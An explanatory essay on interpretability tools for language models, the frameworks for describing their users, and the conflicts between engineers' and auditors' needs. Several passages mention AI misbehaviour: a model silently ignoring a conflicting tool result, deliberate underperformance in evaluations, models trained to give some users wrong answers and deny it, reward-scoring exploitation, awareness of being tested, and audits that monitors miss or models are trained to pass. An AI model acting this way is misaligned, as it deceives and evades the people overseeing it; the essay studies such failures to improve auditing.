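# Interpretability tools for different audiences and tasks

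## What the tools show and who uses them

Interpretability tools are programs for finding out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, and some also let the user change it. People need these tools because developers design a training process instead of writing the network's behaviour by hand. That process sets the billions of numbers (the weights, or parameters) that determine what the network does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can build a capable system without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and that they almost never understand them.

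A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot the same question in ten wordings and compare the replies. A white-box tool reads or changes the model's internals, and understanding what it displays requires knowing roughly how a language model produces text.

### From text to prediction

Current language models are mostly transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. They first split the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has published, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Other models split the word differently.

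Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. In each layer, attention lets a position draw on activations only from itself and earlier positions, and then a component called a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the activations at "The" therefore contain no information about the Colosseum, while those at the last word, "of", can draw on the whole text.

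After the last layer, the unembedding step multiplies the final activation h by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, p = softmax(W·h), by making them positive and scaling them to add up to one. The program picks the next token from these probabilities. A transformer makes such a prediction at every position, including those in the middle of the prompt, but a chat window shows only the predictions that follow the prompt. Each run produces one new token, so for a longer reply the program appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

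### Methods that read internals

Lincroft and colleagues distinguish methods that read an activation without altering it, which show what the model represents, from methods that change an activation and measure the effect, which show what the model uses. Logit lens, probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation verbalizers all belong to the first group, at least in their basic form.

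The logit lens takes an activation from any layer and returns a ranked list of tokens. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method applies the model's unembedding step to an intermediate layer's activation instead of the last layer's, so the list shows the words the model would predict if it stopped there. The model may not end up predicting those words, since later layers may overwrite them, and the list may omit information that the model relies on later. In early layers the method can fail outright, because an intermediate activation may not be in the format that the output step expects (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Rare tokens crowd the top of the early rankings, probably for this reason, which makes those rankings hard to trust according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). A variant, the tuned lens, applies a learned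 transformation before the unembedding step. It decodes more accurately, but Sharkey and colleagues note that it is less faithful to what the model actually computes, in that it is a worse guide to when the model has finished its computation.

A probe is a small classifier. Its builder collects a model's activations on many texts, labels each text (say, "about France" or "not about France"), and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activation alone. Given a new activation, the probe returns a label or a score, but it can detect only what its builder thought to label. High accuracy proves that the activation carries a signal correlated with the label, but not that the model uses that signal. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses to test by intervention. Because activations have so many dimensions, a probe can also learn an accidental pattern in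 the training texts, so its builder has to test it on texts of a different kind.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without labeled data. An SAE is a two-layer network that approximates an activation h as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary: h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction and almost all of the a's are zero for any one activation. The user sees a short list of active features, each with a label that a person or a language model wrote after looking at the texts on which the feature is most active. These labels are guesses based on correlations, and annotators can label the same feature quite differently when the example texts come from a different collection.

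The rewriting also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. This made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary can also miss concepts: SAEs trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts did. A user who searches the dictionary for a concept and finds nothing therefore has little evidence about whether the model represents it.

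An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as a model produced one output from one prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) apply one to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator-like tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", active before the tool was called, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. A list of active features could not give such a specific account. But the strengths of the arrows are estimates from gradients, which are straight-line approximations of what would happen if someone changed a feature, and they can be inaccurate. The graph also leaves out anything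 missing from the feature dictionary, and it covers only one output.

Experts still have to interpret the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that produces ordinary prose. An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about the activations it is given. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive, and then asked them questions unlike those in the training set. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes activations without being given a question. One model writes a description of the activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone,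 and training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate.

Neither kind of training guarantees that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims that anyone could check against the input text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred over neighbouring tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles frequently guess wrong and give an answer even when confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's answer also doesn't show the mechanism behind it,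 and readers are probably more likely to over-believe fluent prose than the other tools' outputs, which are harder to read.

### Methods that change internals

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run and measures how the output changes. The user supplies two prompts that differ as little as possible and chooses a layer and a position. The model runs once on each prompt, then again on the second prompt with the chosen activation replaced by the one from the run on the first prompt.

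In activation patching, the direction of copying determines what the result can show. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour of interest and another does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying an activation from the first run into the second tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while copying from the second into the first tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a patch with no effect is hard to interpret, because the copied activation may not fit its new context, the model may have a second route to the same answer, or the information may be spread across several activations. It also says that before anyone claims to have found a mechanism, patching should restore the behaviour, deleting the component should destroy it, and the effect should hold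 on examples that were not used to find it.

Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation while the model runs, changing h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. The direction may come from the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts, from a probe or from an SAE's dictionary. The result is a changed reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a rhyming couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes with "rabbit" and steered the activation at the line break towards "mouse". This worked about half the time, and some completions were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). They suggest that the plan for the rhyme may matter most at a different layer or may be spread over several tokens. Even consistent success would show only that adding the direction can change the output, not that the model relies on that direction without steering. Any large enough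 addition changes the output somehow, so a random direction of the same size is a useful control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this control in a second steering experiment, and the chosen direction had the larger effect.

Whether someone is reading a model or changing it depends more on how they use a tool than on which tool they use. For example, a user can read an SAE feature and then increase its activation. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, distinguish three things a person may do with a model's internals: inspect them, steer them by degrees, or edit them, which includes targeted changes to the weights. An edit to the weights lasts, whereas a patch or a steering vector affects only the runs it is applied to.

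### The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum

PatchLens is a browser tool that lets people outside machine learning run the logit lens and activation patching. In it, Lincroft and colleagues use a pair of prompts that differ only in the landmark. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The difference between the answers must therefore start with the landmark.

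The logit lens appears as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the token closest to the activation, and clicking it opens the ranked list. Over the word "Tower" at layer 20, the list has "France" in first place and "Paris" in third. This is a little surprising because the model can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so the activation over "Tower" cannot contain anything from "is in the city of", and nothing up to that point in the sentence calls for a city. In the other prompt, the list over "um" (the last piece of "Colosseum") at layer 40 has "Rome" in its top ten but does not include the token that the model finally predicts after "um". The lens therefore picks up associations with the landmark, not just the likely next word, but the grid alone doesn't show whether the model goes on to use those associations.

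The user can test that by patching. They run the Colosseum prompt again and, at layer 20, replace the activation at "um" with the one from "Tower". The prompt's words and the model's weights are unchanged, but the model now answers "Paris".

The activations at positions before "um" cannot change, because they don't depend on later positions. Those after it can draw on the patched activation in the remaining layers, and the effect reaches "of", where the model makes its prediction. In this context, that one activation was enough to change the answer to "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues caution that the patch does not establish that the information is only at that site, or that the same site matters for another pair of landmarks.

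The patch also moved a whole vector. If that vector carried both "France" and "Paris", the model may have gone from the tower to its city or from the country to its capital, and one patch cannot show which. It also cannot show anything about what the prompts have in common. Sharkey and colleagues make this point with a similar pair, the capitals of France and Italy. Patching identifies what makes the two answers differ, but not how the model arrives at a city at all.

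### Five users, one model

"Researcher", "engineer" and "auditor" are names for tasks, which differ in the questions a person would ask about this model. The same person may do all three tasks in a week.

A researcher wants to explain how the model gets from a landmark to its city, and to learn whether the same mechanism links the Alhambra to Granada. One patch is only a starting point, so the researcher has to repeat it across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. The researcher also needs access to the raw activations when a result looks wrong.

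Engineers, who fix or run the model, usually turn to these tools when something has gone wrong. Suppose a travel app built on the model tells customers that the Colosseum is in Paris. The engineer needs to know what caused the error and which change will remove it without damaging other answers. A white-box tool may well be less useful for this than simpler fixes, such as rewording the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could identify hallucinations from a single activation, but simple prompting also did well in an informal experiment.

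An auditor judges whether the model is safe, and so asks about things its answer doesn't reveal, such as whether someone trained it to give certain users the wrong city and to deny it when asked. Sharkey and colleagues list behaviours that tests of inputs and outputs alone may miss, such as deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. They also argue that crude evidence can be useful to auditors. A method that flags both the features that cause deception and those that only recognise it would frustrate a researcher, but it still gives an auditor features to investigate.

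Lay users are people without training in machine learning who use the model or are affected by its decisions. They need to know whether to believe the answer "Rome", and none of the seven methods directly shows this. A display can faithfully show the layer at which "Rome" took shape, but the answer may still be wrong, since a model can reach a false answer by the same route. Huang and colleagues mapped existing interfaces and found that most serve expert auditors and few support lay users.

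The last user is an investigator agent, an AI agent given a set of tools and told to find out what is wrong with another model. It might start with a question as broad as "what has changed in this model since its last version?" and decide for itself which prompts to run and which activations to query. Karvonen and colleagues, and later Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, connected their verbalizers to agents of this kind. An agent reads text easily but has no use for a grid with cells to click on. It can also base its conclusion on a verbalizer's false claim, which the person reading its report may not see.

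All five could start with the same activations from one short sentence about the Colosseum. The researcher would want thousands more activations, the lay user would want hardly any, and the agent would prefer a paragraph of text. One interface may not be able to meet all of these needs.

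## Frameworks for describing users and tasks

Dividing the users of interpretability tools into researchers, engineers, auditors, lay users and investigator agents is only one option, and other divisions lead to different tools. A designer who divides users by job will probably build a tool for each job, while one who divides them by expertise will build a simple version and an advanced version. Earlier theoretical work on how to divide users uses examples of systems that score loan applicants or suggest diagnoses, but most of its categories also apply to language models.

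### Roles

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a machine learning system is interpretable without specifying to whom. They distinguish explainability, which is how well a system can clarify the cause of its outputs, from transparency, which is how much it reveals about its internal workings and training data. They define interpretability as the degree to which a particular person can take in and use what both provide. By these definitions, the logit lens grid in PatchLens offers transparency, but it makes the model more interpretable only to someone who can read the grid.

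They define six roles, shown here for a lender that uses a model to judge applicants.

| Role | Definition | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Owners, who hold the intellectual property, and implementers, who build the system | The lender or an outside developer, and its staff |
| Operators | People who give the system inputs and receive its outputs | Staff who deal with customers |
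| Executors | People who make decisions informed by the outputs | Senior staff who set the lending rules |
| Decision-subjects | People whom the decisions affect | The applicant |
| Data-subjects | People whose personal data went into training | Earlier applicants |
| Examiners | People who audit or investigate the system | Financial regulators, an ombudsman |

One person can hold several roles. Someone using a route-planning app is its operator, the executor who chooses the route, and the decision-subject who has to drive it. The boundaries between roles are also less clear than the table suggests. For a system that advises doctors, Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the executor is the doctor, who is responsible for the treatment, or the patient, who usually makes the final choice.

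A person's role affects what they need. Executors mainly need explanations of outputs. Data-subjects may never see an output, so only transparency helps them. Creators and examiners need both. Examiners' needs also depend on their task. A safety tester, working before release, considers outputs the system might produce. Someone investigating a past decision needs the explanation the system would have given at the time, so its owner must either store explanations or be able to rerun the old version. This could be very expensive for a system that keeps learning after release.

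"Lay user" covers four of the six roles, from the customer typing a question to the person whose data was used in training. Investigator agents would be examiners, and Tomsett and colleagues expected machines to take over some roles. Researchers fit the roles less well. For example, a university researcher who studies how Llama connects landmarks to cities did not build the model and is not checking it against any standard, though "investigate" could perhaps be read broadly enough to include this work.

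### Knowledge and needs

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) criticised this and similar schemes for combining what people know with what they want. Such schemes assume that creators know machine learning and therefore want to examine individual cases, but an auditor may want to examine the same cases while knowing less machine learning. A single role can also include people who need different explanations, such as a doctor and a patient who both act on a diagnosis. Roles also make people's needs look fixed, when those needs change as people get used to a model.

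They also object to scales that run from novice to expert, which tend to leave out what people learn from practice and from their own lives. In one interview study they cite, the clinicians would rank near the bottom of a scale of machine learning expertise, and they asked for a primer on AI. But they already knew from other medical technology that AI output would not be perfect, and they could list cases to test it on.

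Suresh and colleagues instead describe a person's knowledge by its kind and its context. Formal knowledge is textbook theory. Instrumental knowledge is knowing how to apply theory, which people learn by using tools. Personal knowledge comes from experience, includes a person's values and is hard to write down. People can have each kind in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the subject of the model's data) and the milieu (the physical and social setting in which people use the model).

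This gives nine combinations, several of which matter for the lender's model. A data scientist who knows the standard software has instrumental knowledge of machine learning. A sociologist who studies redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, has formal knowledge of the milieu. An applicant whom several banks have turned down has personal knowledge of the milieu. Each might notice a fault that the other two would miss.

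The second half of the framework describes needs at three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which nobody achieves directly. Below these are seven shorter-term objectives, and below those are five tasks that a person can carry out with a tool. One task can serve several objectives:

| Task | Objectives it can serve |
|---|---|
| Assess how reliable one prediction is | Decide how to act on the output; contest a decision |
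| Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | Debug or improve the model; check compliance with standards; decide how to act on the output; contest a decision |
| Find out how much information the model uses | Justify an action to others; learn how the model uses one's own data |
| Find out how different factors influence the output | Learn about the subject; check compliance with standards |
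| Learn the model's strengths and limitations | Decide how to act on the output; debug or improve the model |

Tasks can also build on one another. Someone who wants to improve a model may assess a series of predictions to learn where it is weak, and their trust in it may change as they do. Because tasks and objectives don't match one to one, a tool for detecting discrimination could help a developer, a regulator and a rejected applicant, although each may need the result presented differently.

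To check that these categories were broad enough, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two of them reading each paper. Every category appeared in more than one paper. Twenty-three papers described people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning, but only four described people with formal knowledge of the milieu. Debugging came up in 21 papers and contesting a decision in seven. Most of those seven made a legal case for the need but built nothing to meet it. One aim, persuading the user, did not fit the categories because it is the company's need, not the user's. The counts describe what researchers had written about by 2021, so they are a poor guide to tools for current language models. They probably also understate how much researchers neglected users at the time, since the sample left out papers that presented a new technique without discussing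 who would use it.

### An engineer assigned to an audit

Suppose an engineer at an AI company spent last month fixing faults in a model and now has to audit the next version before release. The 2018 framework allows this engineer to be both a creator (an implementer), because of their job, and an examiner, because of the audit. But these labels don't help much in choosing a tool, because creators and examiners both need explainability and transparency.

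Under the 2021 framework, the engineer has the same formal and instrumental knowledge of machine learning as last month, and the same personal knowledge of which parts of this model tend to go wrong. But their objective has changed from debugging to compliance, which Suresh and colleagues define broadly enough to include a company's internal standards.

An engineer might debug a model one month and audit it the next. Both tasks could be described as "detect mistaken behaviour", but they require different methods. Debugging starts with a complaint, such as a travel app placing the Colosseum in Paris, and ends when the fix works. An attribution graph of that one output might help. An audit starts without a known fault, and finding nothing means little unless the engineer can say how much they searched and how often their method misses real faults. A company that assigned tools by job title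 would overlook this difference and give the engineer a debugger for both jobs.

A user's knowledge still determines what a display can look like. A doctor checking the same release for dangerous medical advice would have the same objective as the engineer and much the same tasks. The doctor could do little with raw activations, but would recognise bad advice that the engineer might accept.

The older framework does capture the fact that this auditor works for the model's owner, which the newer one leaves out. A regulator might reasonably give more weight to an outside auditor's findings, even if both auditors had the same knowledge and objectives.

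### Ways of interacting with a model

Huang and colleagues classify interactions with a model's internals instead of classifying people. They started from recent surveys of mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms. They kept the techniques that had some use beyond explanation and sorted them using General Morphological Analysis, a method that breaks a problem into dimensions with a few values each and then considers every combination that makes sense. Their four dimensions are:

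- **Interaction**, or what the user does: inspect, steer or edit.
- **Target**, or which internals the user works on: activations, components (such as attention heads), circuits (the smallest connected parts of a network that carry out some behaviour) or parameters.
- **Referent**, or what those internals stand for: a concept, a computation, information about the user or a behaviour of the model.
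- **Purpose**: mechanistic understanding, sensemaking (using what the model has learned to understand something else, such as Shakespeare's style), decision support, auditing or control.

Taking one value from each dimension gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations. Huang and colleagues rule out steering parameters, which removes 20 of them. The Colosseum patch would count as an edit to activations that represent a concept, for the purpose of mechanistic understanding. A designer can look for combinations that no tool covers yet. Mapping eleven existing interfaces in this way exposed the shortage of tools for lay users.

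Huang and colleagues treat the end user as a consideration that runs across all four dimensions rather than as a fifth dimension, but they give little argument for this. Their example suggests a reason. A technical user might want to audit a circuit, while someone asking for relationship advice might want to see which of their own experiences led the model to its answer. These two people differ in target, referent and purpose, so a "user" dimension would largely repeat the others. It would also be hard to assign the technical user a single value on it.

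Leaving out the user is a limitation, though, because two people who know different things can make the same choices on all four dimensions and still need different displays. Huang and colleagues suggest progressive disclosure, so that each person can stop at the level of detail they can use. Their categories also don't distinguish between the engineer's two months, because their definition of auditing includes debugging. The objectives of Suresh and colleagues are more precise on this point.

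### Requirements for governance audits

An auditor's task also depends on the rules they audit against. *Position* (2026) borrows the term "audit gap" from research on financial auditing, where it means the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of the accounts expect. The paper compares the access that different rules implicitly require. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, requires only tests of behaviour, whereas California's SB-53 requires some access to internals for claims about catastrophic capabilities.

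*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that behavioural testing alone cannot give regulators the verifiable guarantees they want. It sets eight requirements for audits that use a model's internals. Under these requirements, domain experts define the safety properties, and technical auditors then find and validate the relevant circuits. The explanation must be translated into terms the domain experts use and include an estimate of its coverage (roughly, how much of the relevant computation it accounts for). Finally, the auditors must verify that any correction persists and check it for side effects.

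According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot find circuits automatically at scale, and they cannot translate findings faithfully into domain concepts while measuring coverage. The second failure matters especially for tools with several audiences. Technical auditors produce the findings and domain experts use them, so a translation error can spoil an audit even when the technical work is correct.

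*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a similar pipeline and illustrates it with a family doctor who asks why a model advised against surgery for a 72-year-old patient. The system finds a component that is active when the model reads the patient's age. The component might detect age, numbers above 50, or risk factors in general. To find out which, the system tests it on young patients with many risk factors and elderly patients with few. If the component detects risk, deleting it to remove an age bias would also remove legitimate risk assessment.

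The system writes an explanation for the doctor only after these tests, for example that the advice came mostly from an association between age and risk and not from this patient's clinical signs. The doctor can judge whether that is reasonable, which they could not do with a list of neuron numbers. Barez would measure whether an explanation helps experts catch the model's mistakes, compared with giving them either no explanation or the model's own written reasoning. The proposed measurements also include how often an explanation makes experts reject a correct answer.

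Barez presents this as a research agenda, not a finished system, and one step looks weak. In another example, the doctor asks the system to stop the model from considering hair colour. The system adjusts the model's weights until a second model, which reads the first model's activations, answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. It then verifies the repair by asking the second model again. But the adjustment may only have taught the first model to produce activations that the second misreads. A better check would be a black-box test: changing only the hair colour in the patient's record to see whether the recommendation changes.

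*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives regulators advice based on similar concerns. It recommends that they treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until a person or a causal test has confirmed it, and that the pipeline report its estimated error rate. It also recommends that they reassess earlier analyses whenever developers fine-tune the model, so the audit engineer couldn't reuse last month's findings on the new version without reassessing them.

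### Usefulness and understanding

None of these studies tests whether tools designed with its categories work better than tools designed without them, and a framework could describe every user correctly without helping anyone design a tool. Tomsett and colleagues illustrate their roles with six scenarios and call the result a first draft. Suresh and colleagues show that their vocabulary can describe existing papers, and Huang and colleagues show that theirs can describe existing interfaces. The governance requirements are based on argument.

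A direct test would have two teams build a tool for the same users and model, with only one team using the framework, and compare how well people do with each tool. Suresh and colleagues suggest comparing techniques at the level of tasks, since people can carry out a task directly and experimenters can measure the result. The test would also need an agreed measure of success, but researchers disagree about what that should be. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, say they designed their 2026 programme around the debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches".

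The pragmatic argument is that interpretability should be judged by its usefulness to engineers. Suppose an engineer wants the travel app to stop putting the Colosseum in Paris. The engineer could use a circuit diagram, but could also reword the prompt, read the training data or retrain the model. If the error came from a faulty guidebook in the training data, removing the guidebook and retraining may be enough. Someone who has spent months tracing the circuit may still have a slightly wrong hypothesis, and could break other answers by acting on it. On this view, an explanation is no better just because it is mechanistic. Barez similarly argues, on behalf of doctors and other domain experts, that a method should let people correct a model as well as inspect it, and that the best evidence for an explanation is a successful repair based on it.

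The reply is that understanding has to come first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as producing explanations that meet four conditions. The explanations must concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes through its mechanism and be falsifiable. Usefulness is not a condition. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, so how well an explanation fits a model is a fact that doesn't depend on who is using it.

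There is also a practical reason to put understanding first. A successful repair shows only that the output changed on the cases someone tried, and an engineer who doesn't know the mechanism has little basis for predicting what else changed. In the surgery example, deleting the risk detector might appear to work for the elderly patients who prompted the complaint but cause harm elsewhere. But understanding has no obvious endpoint, and a company with a release next week needs some way to decide that it knows enough.

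The essay *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* takes a middle position, arguing that the field should aim for debuggability, the ability to trace a failure to a specific mechanism, change that mechanism with predictable results, and certify that the change preserves the desired behaviour within stated limits. Each step requires more understanding than the one before. The essay warns that pursuing capability alone would favour systems that are as effective and as opaque as possible, and it claims that debuggability already includes scientific understanding. That last claim seems too strong, because an account of how a model represents geography could be correct and interesting without explaining any failure.

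Usefulness to engineers is a reasonable standard for engineers' tools, because an engineer who fixes a known fault in a model can check the fix against the model's outputs. It is a worse standard for auditors' tools, because auditors may need findings that don't lead to a fix, such as evidence that a model recognises when someone is testing it.

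## Where the requirements of different users conflict

Engineers and auditors judge tools by different standards, so a change that improves a tool for one group can make it worse for the other. A learner wants a result within seconds, while a researcher may need thousands of results before any of them means much. Six conflicts of this kind affect most white-box tools.

### Easy reading and faithfulness

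Lay users, doctors and other experts from outside machine learning want an explanation they can read without training. Researchers and auditors want an explanation that matches what the model computed. One explanation can meet both needs, but they conflict when someone trains or edits an explanation to read well without checking whether it is true, since a false sentence can be just as readable as a true one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's faults, such as its reliance on spurious correlations. Adding a faithfulness score wouldn't resolve the conflict, because researchers can only measure faithfulness indirectly, and their conclusions can vary between tasks or models.

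Natural language autoencoders, for example, are trained to write descriptions from which a second model can accurately rebuild the activation, with a penalty that keeps the wording close to readable English. Neither part of the training rewards truth. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description with two claims: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may need only the first claim. If someone replaced the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

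Šekrst and Geld contrast this with a stricter test. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an attribution graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as the explanation predicted. A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test. But each graph takes a lot of human effort, whereas a verbalizer produces its paragraph without any.

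In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured how much a reader could learn from these descriptions, using the autoencoder's second model as a stand-in for the reader. Given a description, this model had to score the true account of an activation above a rival account. It succeeded in all 320 comparisons with accounts of activations from other conversations. When the rival differed from the true account by a single false claim, it succeeded only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The experiment covered one autoencoder and used the verbalizer's own description as the true account, although that description may contain errors. Still, it suggests that a reader could tell which activation a description belongs to without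 being able to tell which of its claims are true.

Those claims were also easy to check against the transcript because they concerned the text of the conversation. Users can't check claims about the model's plans this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read descriptions for themes and confirm them by other methods, but Šekrst and Geld object that there may be no other method for confirming a hidden objective in a released model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that verbalizers often reflect their own knowledge instead of the target model's activations. For example, a verbalizer that has learned where the Colosseum is might write "Rome" whether or not the activation contains it.

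Editing a description to make it clearer can also make it less informative. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had descriptions rewritten to remove contradictory claims, or shortened to two or three sentences, the activations rebuilt from them became substantially less accurate. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French had little effect on accuracy. A tidy version for lay users would therefore leave out some of what the original conveys about the activation.

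Public descriptions simplify the method even more. Anthropic announced it as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads this will treat the method's output as testimony, or take the absence of anything damning in it as proof of innocence. They cite press coverage that repeated the claim about thoughts, but they didn't test how regulators interpret the output.

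### Short output and full coverage

An engineer fixing a fault wants a short list of likely causes, while an auditor wants to know that the list leaves out nothing important. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, note that monitoring every attention head in a language model can be overwhelming, so tools combine the heads, for instance by taking their average or maximum. The average can hide one unusual head among hundreds of ordinary ones, and the maximum doesn't show how many heads are unusual.

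Suppose someone runs 50 prompts of 40 tokens each, and a sparse autoencoder at one layer has 50 active features per token. That gives 50 × 40 × 50 = 100,000 readings, each consisting of a feature and its strength at one token. At five seconds per reading, a person would need about 139 hours to go through them. Keeping only the strongest 1% leaves 1,000 readings, which would take about 83 minutes.

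This filter suits an engineer whose travel app wrongly locates the Colosseum in Paris. If a feature for Paris is strongly active on the word "Colosseum", it will probably be on the short list, and the engineer can suppress it to see whether the answer changes. If the filter has hidden the real cause, suppressing the listed features won't correct the answer, and the engineer will know to keep looking.

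The auditor gets no such warning. Suppose someone has trained the model to give certain users the wrong city, and a feature related to this is weakly active in 30 of the 100,000 readings. If all 30 fell below the cutoff, the auditor would read 1,000 entries and see no sign of the behaviour. A random 1% sample would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, chance of including at least one of the 30. For a 95% chance, the behaviour would have to appear in about 300 readings. The auditor can at least calculate how likely a random sample is to miss something, which isn't possible with a filter by strength because it removes weak signals every time.

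A "show all" button would show the other 99,000 readings, but not other layers, features missing from the dictionary or prompts that nobody ran. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls for test data that sufficiently cover the relevant groups of people, edge cases and operating conditions, and 50 prompts will rarely cover them all. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in a thousand, a set of 50 has about a 5% chance of including an example.

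Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. They ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each transcript. In one test, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, this method found less awareness than the model had openly stated in its replies. The statement took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so the sample usually missed it. Awareness was also missing from the descriptions of the tokens right next to the statement, so a larger sample might not have been enough.

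### Exploration and a repeatable procedure

Researchers and investigator agents need to change their questions as they learn, but a reader of an audit needs to know that another auditor would have reached the same result. These requirements conflict because anyone exploring a model makes many choices after seeing some of the results, and those choices may affect the conclusion.

Two careful auditors could use the same kind of tool on the same model and write different reports, because the results can depend on which layer they choose and how they word their questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers. A verbalizer for a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned these errors. Verbalizers for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often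 mentioned particular habits that the errors had encouraged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording the questions they put to activation oracles moved scores by about 10% in either direction.

Fixing the layer and the wording in advance would make the reports agree, but if the procedure specified the wrong layer, every auditor would miss the same thing. A company that knew the procedure could also train its model to pass. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a compromise in which audits follow a standard process but auditors choose the specific methods and can change the scope when they find something unexpected. They also want to protect audit criteria against gaming, which is hard to combine with the transparent and reproducible procedures they want. An auditor could perhaps publish the criteria afterwards, but would then need new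 ones for the next audit.

Another option is to let people explore freely and standardise what they must show at the end. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims that a small circuit performs some task, and a tool that uses a language model to search the written explanation for evidence on each point. This would catch a researcher who never tested whether the circuit was necessary, but probably not one who tried twenty circuits and wrote up the best, since the explanation need not mention the other nineteen.

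### Editing and an untouched record

An engineer needs to change the model, and an auditor needs evidence of how it behaved before the change. If they share a system, the engineer's work can destroy the auditor's evidence. For example, if the engineer suppresses the Paris feature and forgets to undo this, an auditor who examines the model the next day will find no sign that it ever confused the two cities. Editing the weights is worse than leaving a feature suppressed, because nobody can rerun the original model unless someone kept a copy.

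The damage may also extend beyond the fault the engineer meant to fix. Huang and colleagues note that existing steering vectors can have unintended effects on unrelated behaviour. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that auditors use statistical signatures to check that the released model is the one they examined.

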